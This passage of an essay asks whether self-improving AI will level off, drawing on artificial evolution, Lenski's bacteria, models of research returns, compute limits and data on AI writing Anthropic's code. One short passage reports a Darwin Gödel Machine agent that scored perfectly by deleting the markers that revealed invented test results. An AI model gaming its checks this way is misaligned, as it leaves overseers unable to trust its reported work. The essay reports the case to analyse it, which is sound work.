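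The loops shrank, much like the programs in Tierra, because small loops take less time to copy. Later work found far more genetic variety among the loops than researchers had expected, and giving loops ways to protect themselves helped maintain different species. But neither result shows a trend towards more complex loops.

### POET and recent systems

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber published in 2019, varies the environment as well as the organisms. The organisms are neural networks that control a simulated two-legged robot, and the environments are obstacle courses. POET starts with nearly flat ground and makes new courses by changing features such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps. It keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current networks, and trains a network on each. It also regularly tests whether a network from one course does better on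 a second course than the network being trained there.

These transfers let POET produce networks that could handle some very hard courses, while networks trained only on those courses failed. A useful skill had often developed first on a different course. However, the original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle. In 2020, the researchers added a generator that could produce many more shapes of terrain. The number of new courses that the system created and solved levelled off with the original generator but was still rising with the new one when the run ended.

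Newer systems automate more of the experimenter's work. Flow-Lenia is a family of artificial worlds in which patterns form and interact in a continuous substance. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, the "AI scientist" is a program that chooses which worlds to run, searching for behaviour unlike what it has already found. It found more varied behaviour than random choices did, but finding many kinds of world doesn't show that evolution in any of them would continue for long.

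Language models can also replace random mutation, as they do in AlphaEvolve. In Digital Red Queen, an experiment published by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues in January 2026, a language model writes and modifies programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. The goal of each round is to find a program that can beat the winners of all earlier rounds. Over successive rounds, the winners became better at fighting human-written programs that had played no part in the search, but the winners from separate runs also became more alike in their behaviour.

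### Lenski's bacteria

A common explanation of the plateaus is that any population in an unchanging environment must eventually run out of ways to improve. Richard Lenski, who also led the Avida study, has tested this with living organisms. In 1988, he started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Each day, his team moves a hundredth of each population into a new flask of the same weak sugar solution, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. The team regularly freezes samples so it can later revive old bacteria and make them compete with their descendants.

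Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two formulas for how fitness changes over time. Fitness here is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by their ancestor's when the two compete in the same flask. If t is the number of generations, the formulas are

- curve with a ceiling: fitness = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4,431)
- power law: fitness = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

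The curve with a ceiling has a maximum fitness of about 1.70, while the power law has no maximum. Both fitted the first 50,000 generations well, though the power law fitted better. The team then ran more than 1,100 new competitions, using bacteria from as late as generation 60,000. Average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the curve with a ceiling only 1.3 per cent. Fitness rose in all nine populations that the team could still measure this way.

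Growth under the power law still slows severely. After the early generations, predicted fitness rises by about 24 per cent with each tenfold increase in generations. It reaches 1.72 at 60,000 generations, which take about 25 years of daily transfers. Continuing to 600,000 generations would take another 225 years and raise it only to about 2.15.

Higher fitness in this experiment means doing better in direct competition. *The stagnation paradox* notes that it does not mean growing faster in isolation, and that the evolved populations produced fewer but larger cells than their ancestor when each grew separately. The choice of measure could also create or hide a plateau. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) simulated bacteria whose fitness levelled off when measured per day but kept rising when measured per generation. In Lenski's experimental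 data, both measures showed the same long-term trend, but which population was fittest depended on the measure.

One of the 12 populations also evolved the ability to eat the citrate in the flasks, which the ancestor could not use as food in these conditions. On the experiment's website, The LTEE, Lenski writes that he chose the simplest environment he could to limit such novelty, and that the bacteria "have proven me wrong".

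Evolution in a simple, constant environment can therefore keep producing improvements for tens of thousands of generations. But the bacteria started with a genome of more than four million letters, and each flask holds hundreds of millions of cells, compared with 3,600 programs in an Avida population. The experiment is better evidence that improvement can continue than that complexity will grow.

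### Testing the explanations

Several explanations attribute the plateaus to the environment, which may reward too few abilities. POET kept going for longer with a better course generator, which supports this. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* provides further support from a version of Avida with parasites. A parasite can infect a host only if the parasite performs one of the logical functions that the host uses to collect resources, so a host can escape by switching to a function that the parasites can't perform. Hosts evolved more complex functions with parasites than without them.

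According to *Creativity in Evolution*, organisms should be part of each other's environment, because each adaptation then changes what others must adapt to. Tierra met this condition, since it had parasites, but its programs still shrank to a limit. Its arms race rewarded tricks that made programs shorter, while Avida's arms race rewarded harder functions. Whether evolution levels off therefore depends on which abilities the other organisms make useful, as well as on whether the environment keeps changing.

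Another explanation is that the interpreter, the rules that turn an organism's code into behaviour, cannot evolve. Barricelli's rule could turn numbers only into Tac Tix strategies, whereas von Neumann's machines carried their own interpreter on the tape and could in principle change it. None of these experiments compared a fixed interpreter with an evolving one while keeping everything else the same. Life on Earth is evidence against this explanation, since it has kept evolving even though the genetic code has hardly changed in billions of years. A fixed interpreter seems to be a serious obstacle only if it can produce few kinds of behaviour.

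The experiments may also have been too small. Channon tested this in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, using a world he had built in which agents fight and reproduce. He measured an agent's complexity by how many different genes helped build its neural network. He tried four world sizes, which limit the population, and four limits on the number of neurons per agent, and ran the system 20 times for each combination.

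When Channon raised only one of the limits, the complexity of the most complex agents leveled off. When he raised both together, complexity kept rising over the whole range he tested, so the plateau in Geb was partly due to a shortage of resources. But complexity rose only with the logarithm of whichever limit was lower, so each doubling of that limit added about the same amount. If each doubling added one gene, adding ten genes would require about 1,000 times the capacity.

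More computing time alone has helped less. In the Tierra runs that favoured short programs, extra time did not take a run past its limit. Standish later ran Tierra for 10 billion steps, more than three times as long as Ray's longest run, and found no open-ended growth in complexity (*The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*).

Standish was mainly testing whether Tierra levels off because nothing favours complexity. He made each program's processor time proportional to its length raised to a power p. When p is 0, all programs get the same time, and a program twice as long takes about twice as long to copy itself. When p is 1, the extra time makes up for the extra length, and programs grow until one fills more than half the memory and can't reproduce. When p is 0.96, a program twice as long copies itself only about 3 per cent more slowly, so a modest benefit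 from the extra code could outweigh the delay.

The most complex programs appeared when p was about 0.95 or 0.96. One was nearly twice as complex as Ray's ancestor program, but it appeared early, and complexity did not keep growing. Weakening the pressure for short programs therefore raised the maximum complexity but did not remove the plateau. Standish also replaced the computer's pseudorandom numbers with ones from physical sources, since a deterministic program can hardly increase its own Kolmogorov complexity, but the difference was too small to be convincing. He called the whole experiment a small pilot study.

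The explanation with the best experimental support is a lack of stepping stones, meaning simpler abilities that are useful in themselves and make harder ones reachable. In Avida, removing the rewards for all the simpler functions reduced the success rate from 46 per cent to zero. The instructions, the interpreter and the reward for the final function stayed the same, so the missing rewards caused the failure. POET also supports this explanation, because it solved some courses only with skills developed on others.

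Different simulated worlds seem to stall for different reasons, so these explanations are compatible. Changing the suspected cause often raised or delayed the plateau, as happened with better courses in POET, parasites in Avida and larger worlds in Geb. This is evidence against a general law that evolution in a computer must stop at some level. But nobody has found a combination of changes that reproduces the long history of new forms in nature.

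### The argument from analogy

The argument that self-improving AI will stall for the same reasons can be put in three steps:

1. Artificial evolution has usually levelled off.
2. Self-improving AI is similar, because it also generates variants of programs and keeps those that do well.
3. Self-improving AI will therefore probably level off too.

The second step needs the most support, because resemblance in general is not enough. AI research must also resemble artificial evolution in whatever makes artificial evolution stall. The main points of comparison are these:

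| | Artificial evolution | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mostly random errors | Ideas from people and models that know the field |
| Environment | A small world with fixed rules | Benchmarks, scientific problems and real users |
| Tests | Survival or a short list of rewards | Anything from exact measurements to doubtful judgements |
| Resources | Usually fixed during a run | Growing as companies buy more chips |
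| Redesign of the process | Usually only by the experimenter | By people and, increasingly, by models |

The analogy works best for agents that improve themselves against a fixed benchmark. The benchmark acts like Avida's list of nine functions, because an agent gains nothing from an ability the benchmark doesn't test. A benchmark that gives no credit for partial progress may also fail as the EQU-only experiment did, because agents would have no reason to keep the simpler skills that a hard task requires.

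Selecting for a score can produce unwanted shortcuts in both artificial evolution and AI research. Tierra's parasites reproduced faster by losing their copying routine and using a neighbour's. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent scored on eliminating invented test results got a perfect score by deleting the markers that revealed them. A language model that proposed better changes would not prevent this, and might find the shortcuts sooner.

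A defender of the analogy can also point out that many of AI research's advantages come from outside the AI systems. People write new benchmarks when the old ones become too easy, companies pay for more chips, and users find faults that the tests missed. A self-improving system that had to work without this help would be much more like a sealed world such as Tierra. The record of artificial evolution therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI systems can keep improving on their own than to doubt continued progress in laboratories where people still do part of the work.

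The strongest objection to the analogy is that an AI system that does research has a job more like Ray's than like that of the programs in Tierra. When Barricelli's numbers stopped changing in interesting ways, he worked out what was missing and changed the rules. POET's designers did the same when its supply of courses ran low. Unlike the evolving programs, a capable AI researcher could examine its world, guess why progress had stopped and build a better one, at least for the software under its control.

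AI research also has a much better source of variation than random mutation, as AlphaEvolve showed. A language model can change several parts of a program at once, so it can sometimes make an improvement that would otherwise take many separate mutations, some of them harmful. In Avida, evolution had to wait for such a sequence to occur by chance. A model's knowledge has gaps, though, and the convergence in Digital Red Queen suggests that its proposals may be less varied than they appear.

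Human culture may be a closer precedent for AI research than artificial life is. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* treats it as a second real example of open-ended evolution that may have developed from more limited beginnings. Science and engineering are part of human culture, and language models learn from its writing. But human culture has always had contact with the physical world and many people to test its ideas, so it doesn't show that a closed AI system could keep improving.

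People have redesigned artificial worlds for about 70 years without producing one that clearly matches the creativity of life, so the ability to redesign a process doesn't guarantee that it will keep going. But this record doesn't settle whether AI research will level off. The effort has been small and irregular, and Sayama and Nehaniv say that research on evolution in cellular automata was nearly dormant for about a decade. The goal was also more demanding than the one in Good's argument, which requires many large gains in capability but not an endless supply of new forms.

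Artificial evolution has regularly leveled off in systems whose rules, rewards and resources mostly stayed fixed. This is good reason to expect that agents selected on one unchanging benchmark will eventually stop improving in useful ways. It is much weaker evidence that AI research will level off when AI systems can write new tests, run experiments and change the research methods. None of the experiments identifies a level of capability that AI systems cannot pass.

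A slowdown is more plausible than a ceiling, since both Geb and Lenski's bacteria kept improving, though further gains required rapidly increasing resources. If AI research had Geb's logarithmic returns, capability would rise steadily as long as resources kept doubling at regular intervals, and would stop rising when the doubling stopped.

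## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

The pace premise depends on which of two effects is stronger. A better AI system can do research faster, so the next improvement can come sooner. But researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates only if research ability improves faster than the problems get harder.

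### A model with a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let S be software efficiency, so that when S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

If r is 1, each doubling of S takes twice as much new research as the one before. But there are also twice as many researchers, so it takes the same time. In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers do it:

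time for one doubling ÷ time for the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Economists usually write this as a growth rate. The percentage growth of software per year is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). When r is 1, the exponent is zero and growth is steadily exponential. When r is above 1, growth speeds up as S rises, and when r is below 1, it slows down. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

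| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the last doubling | 1.74 times | 2 times | 2.46 times |
| Time needed, compared with the last doubling | 0.87 times | the same | 1.23 times |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 6.4 years |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

With r = 1.25, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years, because the doubling times in years, 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + ..., never add up to more than 7.7. With r = 0.77, the total time has no limit, but efficiency still passes every level eventually, growing roughly as time to the power 3.3. A low r therefore slows growth without capping it. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria also followed a power law, though with a far smaller exponent.

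The model assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they duplicate some of each other's work, so that twice as many produce only 41 per cent more, then at r = 1.25 each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before, instead of 87 per cent. The dividing line between doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down is still r = 1.

A higher S means more AI researchers but not cleverer ones, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on improving their own intelligence. But Genewein and colleagues point out that steady gains in capability might require exponentially more effective computing power (hardware and software efficiency combined). In that case, even exponential growth in S would bring only slow progress.

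### Why neither curve can continue for ever

The curve for r = 1.25 reaches infinite efficiency on a definite date, which is impossible. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this to happen. The curve might still fit well for a while, just as an exponential curve fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

He also shows that the infinity depends on the time each generation takes. Suppose every generation takes six months and capability, on some scale, goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, squaring each time. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date. It can reach infinity only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero, but any real system needs some time to design, train and test its successor.

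The slowing curve is no more reliable as a long-term forecast. A new approach to AI could open up new easy discoveries and raise r. Companies could also buy more chips. If the stock of chips doubled every year, software in the model with r = 0.77 would eventually settle at about 3.3 doublings a year. This growth would be fast but not autonomous, because it would depend on the supply of chips.

### Estimates of r

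Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research. The main estimates come from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*:

| Field | Estimate of r | Measure of research |
|---|---|---|
| The chess engine Stockfish | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
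| Computer vision, reinforcement learning, logic solvers and linear programming | Medians above 1 | Number of authors |
| Language models | Above 1 | Number of papers |
| Language models | About 0.96 | Staff and computing power at OpenAI |
| The whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Research effort |

Stockfish has the best data, because its developers record how much each accepted change improves its play. Epoch AI calculated how much extra computing time would have produced the same gains. The estimate of r has a standard error of 0.15, so an r slightly above 1 is still possible. For each of the other four kinds of software, Epoch AI had only a single average rate of progress.

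The figure of 0.96 for language models follows from four numbers in Ho and Whitfill. Each year between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With a weight of two thirds on computing power and one third on staff, research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. Dividing the 1.1 for software efficiency by 1.15 gives 0.96.

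Both measures of language-model research leave out relevant work. The count of papers omits ideas from other fields, such as a method of connecting a network's layers that came largely from computer vision. OpenAI's figures omit academic work that the company used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that the rate of software progress was constant, although the arrival of reasoning models may have increased it.

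These estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1, but they suggest that returns to research are much higher in software than in the economy as a whole.

Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of all the feedback loops through which better algorithms lead to the discovery of further ones. If the total exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own. For example, suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent directly, and by another 0.3 per cent because it makes AI models better at research. The total is 0.8, so growth slows down unless something else increases.

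The economists estimate that the total would reach 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, made research 15 per cent more productive. They put the gain per point since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9 per cent, though they think it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of them call this calibration "very loose". The note lists several bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration, but the two don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

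### Recursive criticality

A model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds delays and competing laboratories. It centres on a number R that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much productivity falls because the remaining problems are harder. Suppose a gain could make research 3 per cent more productive, half of that benefit remains, and harder problems reduce productivity by 2 per cent. Then R, which is *a*χ ÷ σ, is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, and the effect of the gain fades over successive cycles. If 80 per cent of the benefit remained, R would be 1.2 and the effect would grow.

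In this model, extra money or staff speeds up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that R is above 1, and people may not notice when R first passes 1.

The time it takes for an improvement to lead to better research limits how fast gains can build on each other. However much research a laboratory does, the effect of a gain cannot grow faster than ln(R) ÷ delay. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that minimum.

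R also falls as current methods approach their limits and σ rises. Burtsev illustrates this with a scale on which present capability is 0 and the limit of current methods is 1. He puts human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Varying only the strength of the feedback, a, gives these times:

| a | Highest value of R | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
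| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even feedback with R far below 1 saves more than 20 years in total. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ for AI research, so these figures are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years in the first row to match expert surveys and the other values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour.

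R can exceed 1 for a group of laboratories even when it is below 1 for each laboratory alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, and each unit of gain at one also produces 0.4 units at the other. If both gain 1 unit in one cycle, each gains 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1 units, in the next. In Burtsev's scenarios, an open group of laboratories went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories with a quarter more research effort took 6.1 years. Measuring one company's progress could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

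### Computing power for experiments

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the interviews and data in 5. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so a laboratory that automated its staff's work but added no chips would have far more ideas than it could test.

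The estimates of r don't account for this, because they come from a period when staff and computing power grew together. Ho and Whitfill assume that doubling the number of researchers raises research output by only 26 per cent if computing power stays fixed, while doubling both doubles output. Under that assumption, the effective r falls to a third of the original estimate, so 0.96 becomes 0.32, and all their other estimates fall below 1 too.

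A more pessimistic formula makes computing power an absolute limit on the speed of research. If L is the number of researchers and K the computing power, both relative to today, and the two have equal weight, then

speed of research = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When it is negative, no number of researchers can fully make up for a lack of chips. With ρ = −0.2 and K fixed at 1, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up research about tenfold, and an unlimited number would speed it up at most 32-fold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts this maximum at about 30.

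But the maximum depends heavily on ρ. It is 2 if ρ is −1 and about 1,000 if ρ is −0.1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. They found that researchers could replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but that each needed the other in a second version that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models.

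### Can better ideas replace computing power?

The case that AI systems can build more capable successors rests on the trend in algorithmic efficiency, which improves as a given level of performance takes less computing power to reach. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues give a factor of 3 for image recognition over a longer period. They also cite *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year across modern models.

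In an Anthropic post of 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to the post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

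Both statements can be true because better ideas reduce the computing power needed to train a model, but finding and testing them also takes computing power. The sixfold improvement happened while companies were rapidly adding chips, so it doesn't show what researchers could have discovered with a fixed supply. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

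Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps less if ideas that work in small models may fail in large ones, because testing them properly then takes a full-sized training run, and the largest models keep growing. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would be better evidence than past trends.

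### Steps that cannot be sped up

Suppose people spend 60 days writing code and planning experiments for a new model, and the training run then takes 40 days. If AI does the coding and planning ten times as fast, that work takes 6 days and the whole cycle falls from 100 days to 46, making it 2.2 times as fast. If AI does it a thousand times as fast, the cycle still takes just over 40 days and is only 2.5 times as fast. Halving the training time would then shorten the cycle far more than any further speedup in coding and planning.

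Eth and Davidson's answer also applies here. More efficient algorithms can shorten the training run, and a company can choose to train a smaller model more quickly. Runs could therefore become shorter than 40 days, although every run takes some time.

More chips don't always help, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of changes and tests. A laboratory couldn't avoid the rounds by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store in the observable universe.

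AI systems doing research also have to divide up the work and combine their results. They should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything an existing one knows. But copies tend to miss the same things, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

He concludes that the outcome depends on how quickly technology improves the capacity to use many researchers at once. If that capacity grows as fast as the number of researchers, the usual models hold. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it grows only exponentially, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Past data can't distinguish these cases, because laboratories have always been able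 to use more researchers than they had.

### Chips and the physical world

The model with fixed chips shows what software alone could do. If computing power ran short, further progress would have to wait until more factories, power stations and data centres were built. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips adds a year to the time between an investment and the finished hardware. On that assumption, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as past growth would suggest.

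Burtsev's model includes a similar constraint. In one scenario, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the available computing power grows by 28 per cent a year. If companies reach human-level AI with twice the computing power it needs, the remaining 50-fold increase takes about 16 years, whereas reaching superintelligence would take 12 if hardware never ran short. If they have eight times what it needs, hardware causes no delay. The factor of 100 is an assumption, and more efficient software could reduce it.

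Better AI could also help to design chips and run factories, but some of that work involves physical experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. More intelligent agents were better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but each test took just as long. Even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100, compared with 9.4 when each took 1.

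Intelligence helps an agent avoid useless tests, so its value depends on how many tests are useless. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful, and an ordinary agent picks a useful one 19 per cent of the time. An agent that always picks a useful one is then about five times as fast, and no agent can do better without faster tests. Luuk assumes that intelligence never shortens a test, although a capable AI might design quicker tests, run many at once or replace some with simulations. This limit slows research that depends on slow physical tests, such as work on new chip materials. It matters less for the design of training algorithms, which a laboratory can test by computation.

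### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that recursive improvement is already common and doesn't lead to explosive growth. His best example is science, which produces instruments, computers and theories that help scientists produce better ones. The number of scientists has also grown enormously. Yet he judged that scientific progress has been roughly linear, because each field gets harder and coordinating more people takes more effort.

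The low estimates of r for the US economy support him on this point. But automated AI research differs from science because an improvement in AI efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers straight away, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't create new physicists. The returns to software research also seem higher. Science is therefore strong evidence that problems get harder, but weaker evidence about how fast automated researchers would multiply.

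Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain can do little without language, tools and the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation, so making one brain cleverer would not let it outpace everyone else. This is a good objection to the idea of a lone program that rewrites itself into a superintelligence. It is weaker against a research organisation, which has many models and people, their tools, and a record of earlier results.

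### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that models are becoming central to developing their successors, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential because some of the benefit is lost at each step. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's average error in predicting text. But a lower error does not always make a model more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

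Lambert also quotes an argument by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Allen's evidence was that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is a poor measure, since it counts every patent equally and has no direct connection with AI research.

The point about losses is stronger, but losses alone don't decide whether progress accelerates. In Burtsev's formula, they appear as a value of χ below 1. If half of every improvement is lost, R is still above 1 as long as a is more than twice σ. Lambert's conclusion also requires losses to grow as the process expands, and he claims that they do, writing that more computing power and more agents bring more "loss and repetition". Trammell gives a reason this might happen, but he also thinks better coordination could delay it. Nobody has measured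 which effect is larger.

Lambert's other objection, that AI can automate only narrow tasks, depends on the abilities of current models. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, progress is limited by how well models judge ideas, just as models that trained on answers they had graded themselves were limited by how well they graded. This would slow progress until models became better judges, but it sets no fixed limit.

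### Physical ceilings

Some limits would apply even with perfect research. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. An AI chip uses about a trillionth of a joule per arithmetic operation, which is hundreds of millions of times as much, although each operation erases many bits. In principle, computers that never erase anything could go below Landauer's limit.

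The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a large computer can exchange results. A signal takes at least a millionth of a second to cross a data centre 300 metres wide, and a single chip can do about a billion operations in that time. Spreading a long calculation over a larger area therefore can't speed it up much if its steps depend on each other.

Current manufacturing methods may reach their limits much sooner. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Thorstad's paper, the smallest transistors are about ten atoms across and chip factories have become extremely expensive. But these limits apply to making transistors smaller, and designers can also improve how they arrange them.

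Software efficiency has a ceiling too, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation. If a training run of 10^26 operations became six times as efficient every year, it would need only one operation after about 33 years. The trend must end before then. Nobody knows how close current methods are to the minimum for any broad range of abilities.

### Problems that are hard for every computer

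Computer scientists have also looked for problems that no algorithm can solve quickly. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a proof that a computer checked step by step, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Many results that had assumed the hypothesis lost their support. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, based on an algorithm that a Claude model had found. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential, but that does not necessarily make it practical. For example,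 a running time of 2^√n also grows that slowly, but 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps, or about 10^30.

The larger question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a computer can do this, and the algorithm for doing so is fast in practice, finding a mathematical proof of reasonable length might be little harder than checking one. The question is still open, but most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, some problems with easily checked solutions will stay hard for every successor.

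An AI system that designs its successor doesn't need to find the best possible design, only a better one, so a proof that a problem is hard to solve exactly in every case doesn't rule out improvement. For example, mathematicians have proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position in chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes exponential time. AlphaZero still became far better at ordinary chess than its makers without solving the game.

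## How far AI now builds AI

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research their own models do, and METR spent eleven weeks of 2026 at Anthropic studying how much difference this makes. AI does most of the work when someone has already set the goal and a program can check the result, but much less when someone has to decide what is worth trying.

### Writing the code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code merged at Anthropic, by the company's count. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that no person wrote either. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic put the share for September 2026 at over 90 per cent in a securities filing, Infobae reported that October.

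The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. According to the October filing, daily code contributed per engineer had reached more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if the rest of an engineer's job is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much faster coding can increase the amount of code. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding and half on everything else, and every project needs both in the same proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, the engineer could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. Under the same bottleneck, an eightfold increase would mean that coding used to take at least seven eighths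 of the day. A likelier explanation is that engineers now ask for a lot of code that they would not have bothered to write before.

In one example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so although they were useful, they didn't save anyone four years of work.

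### Running experiments

Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against expecting real training runs to become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

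Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed, from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing power.

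The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, as they did for AlphaEvolve, though the agents had a much more open question.

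### Judging results and choosing what to try

An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, whether a person or Claude wrote it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

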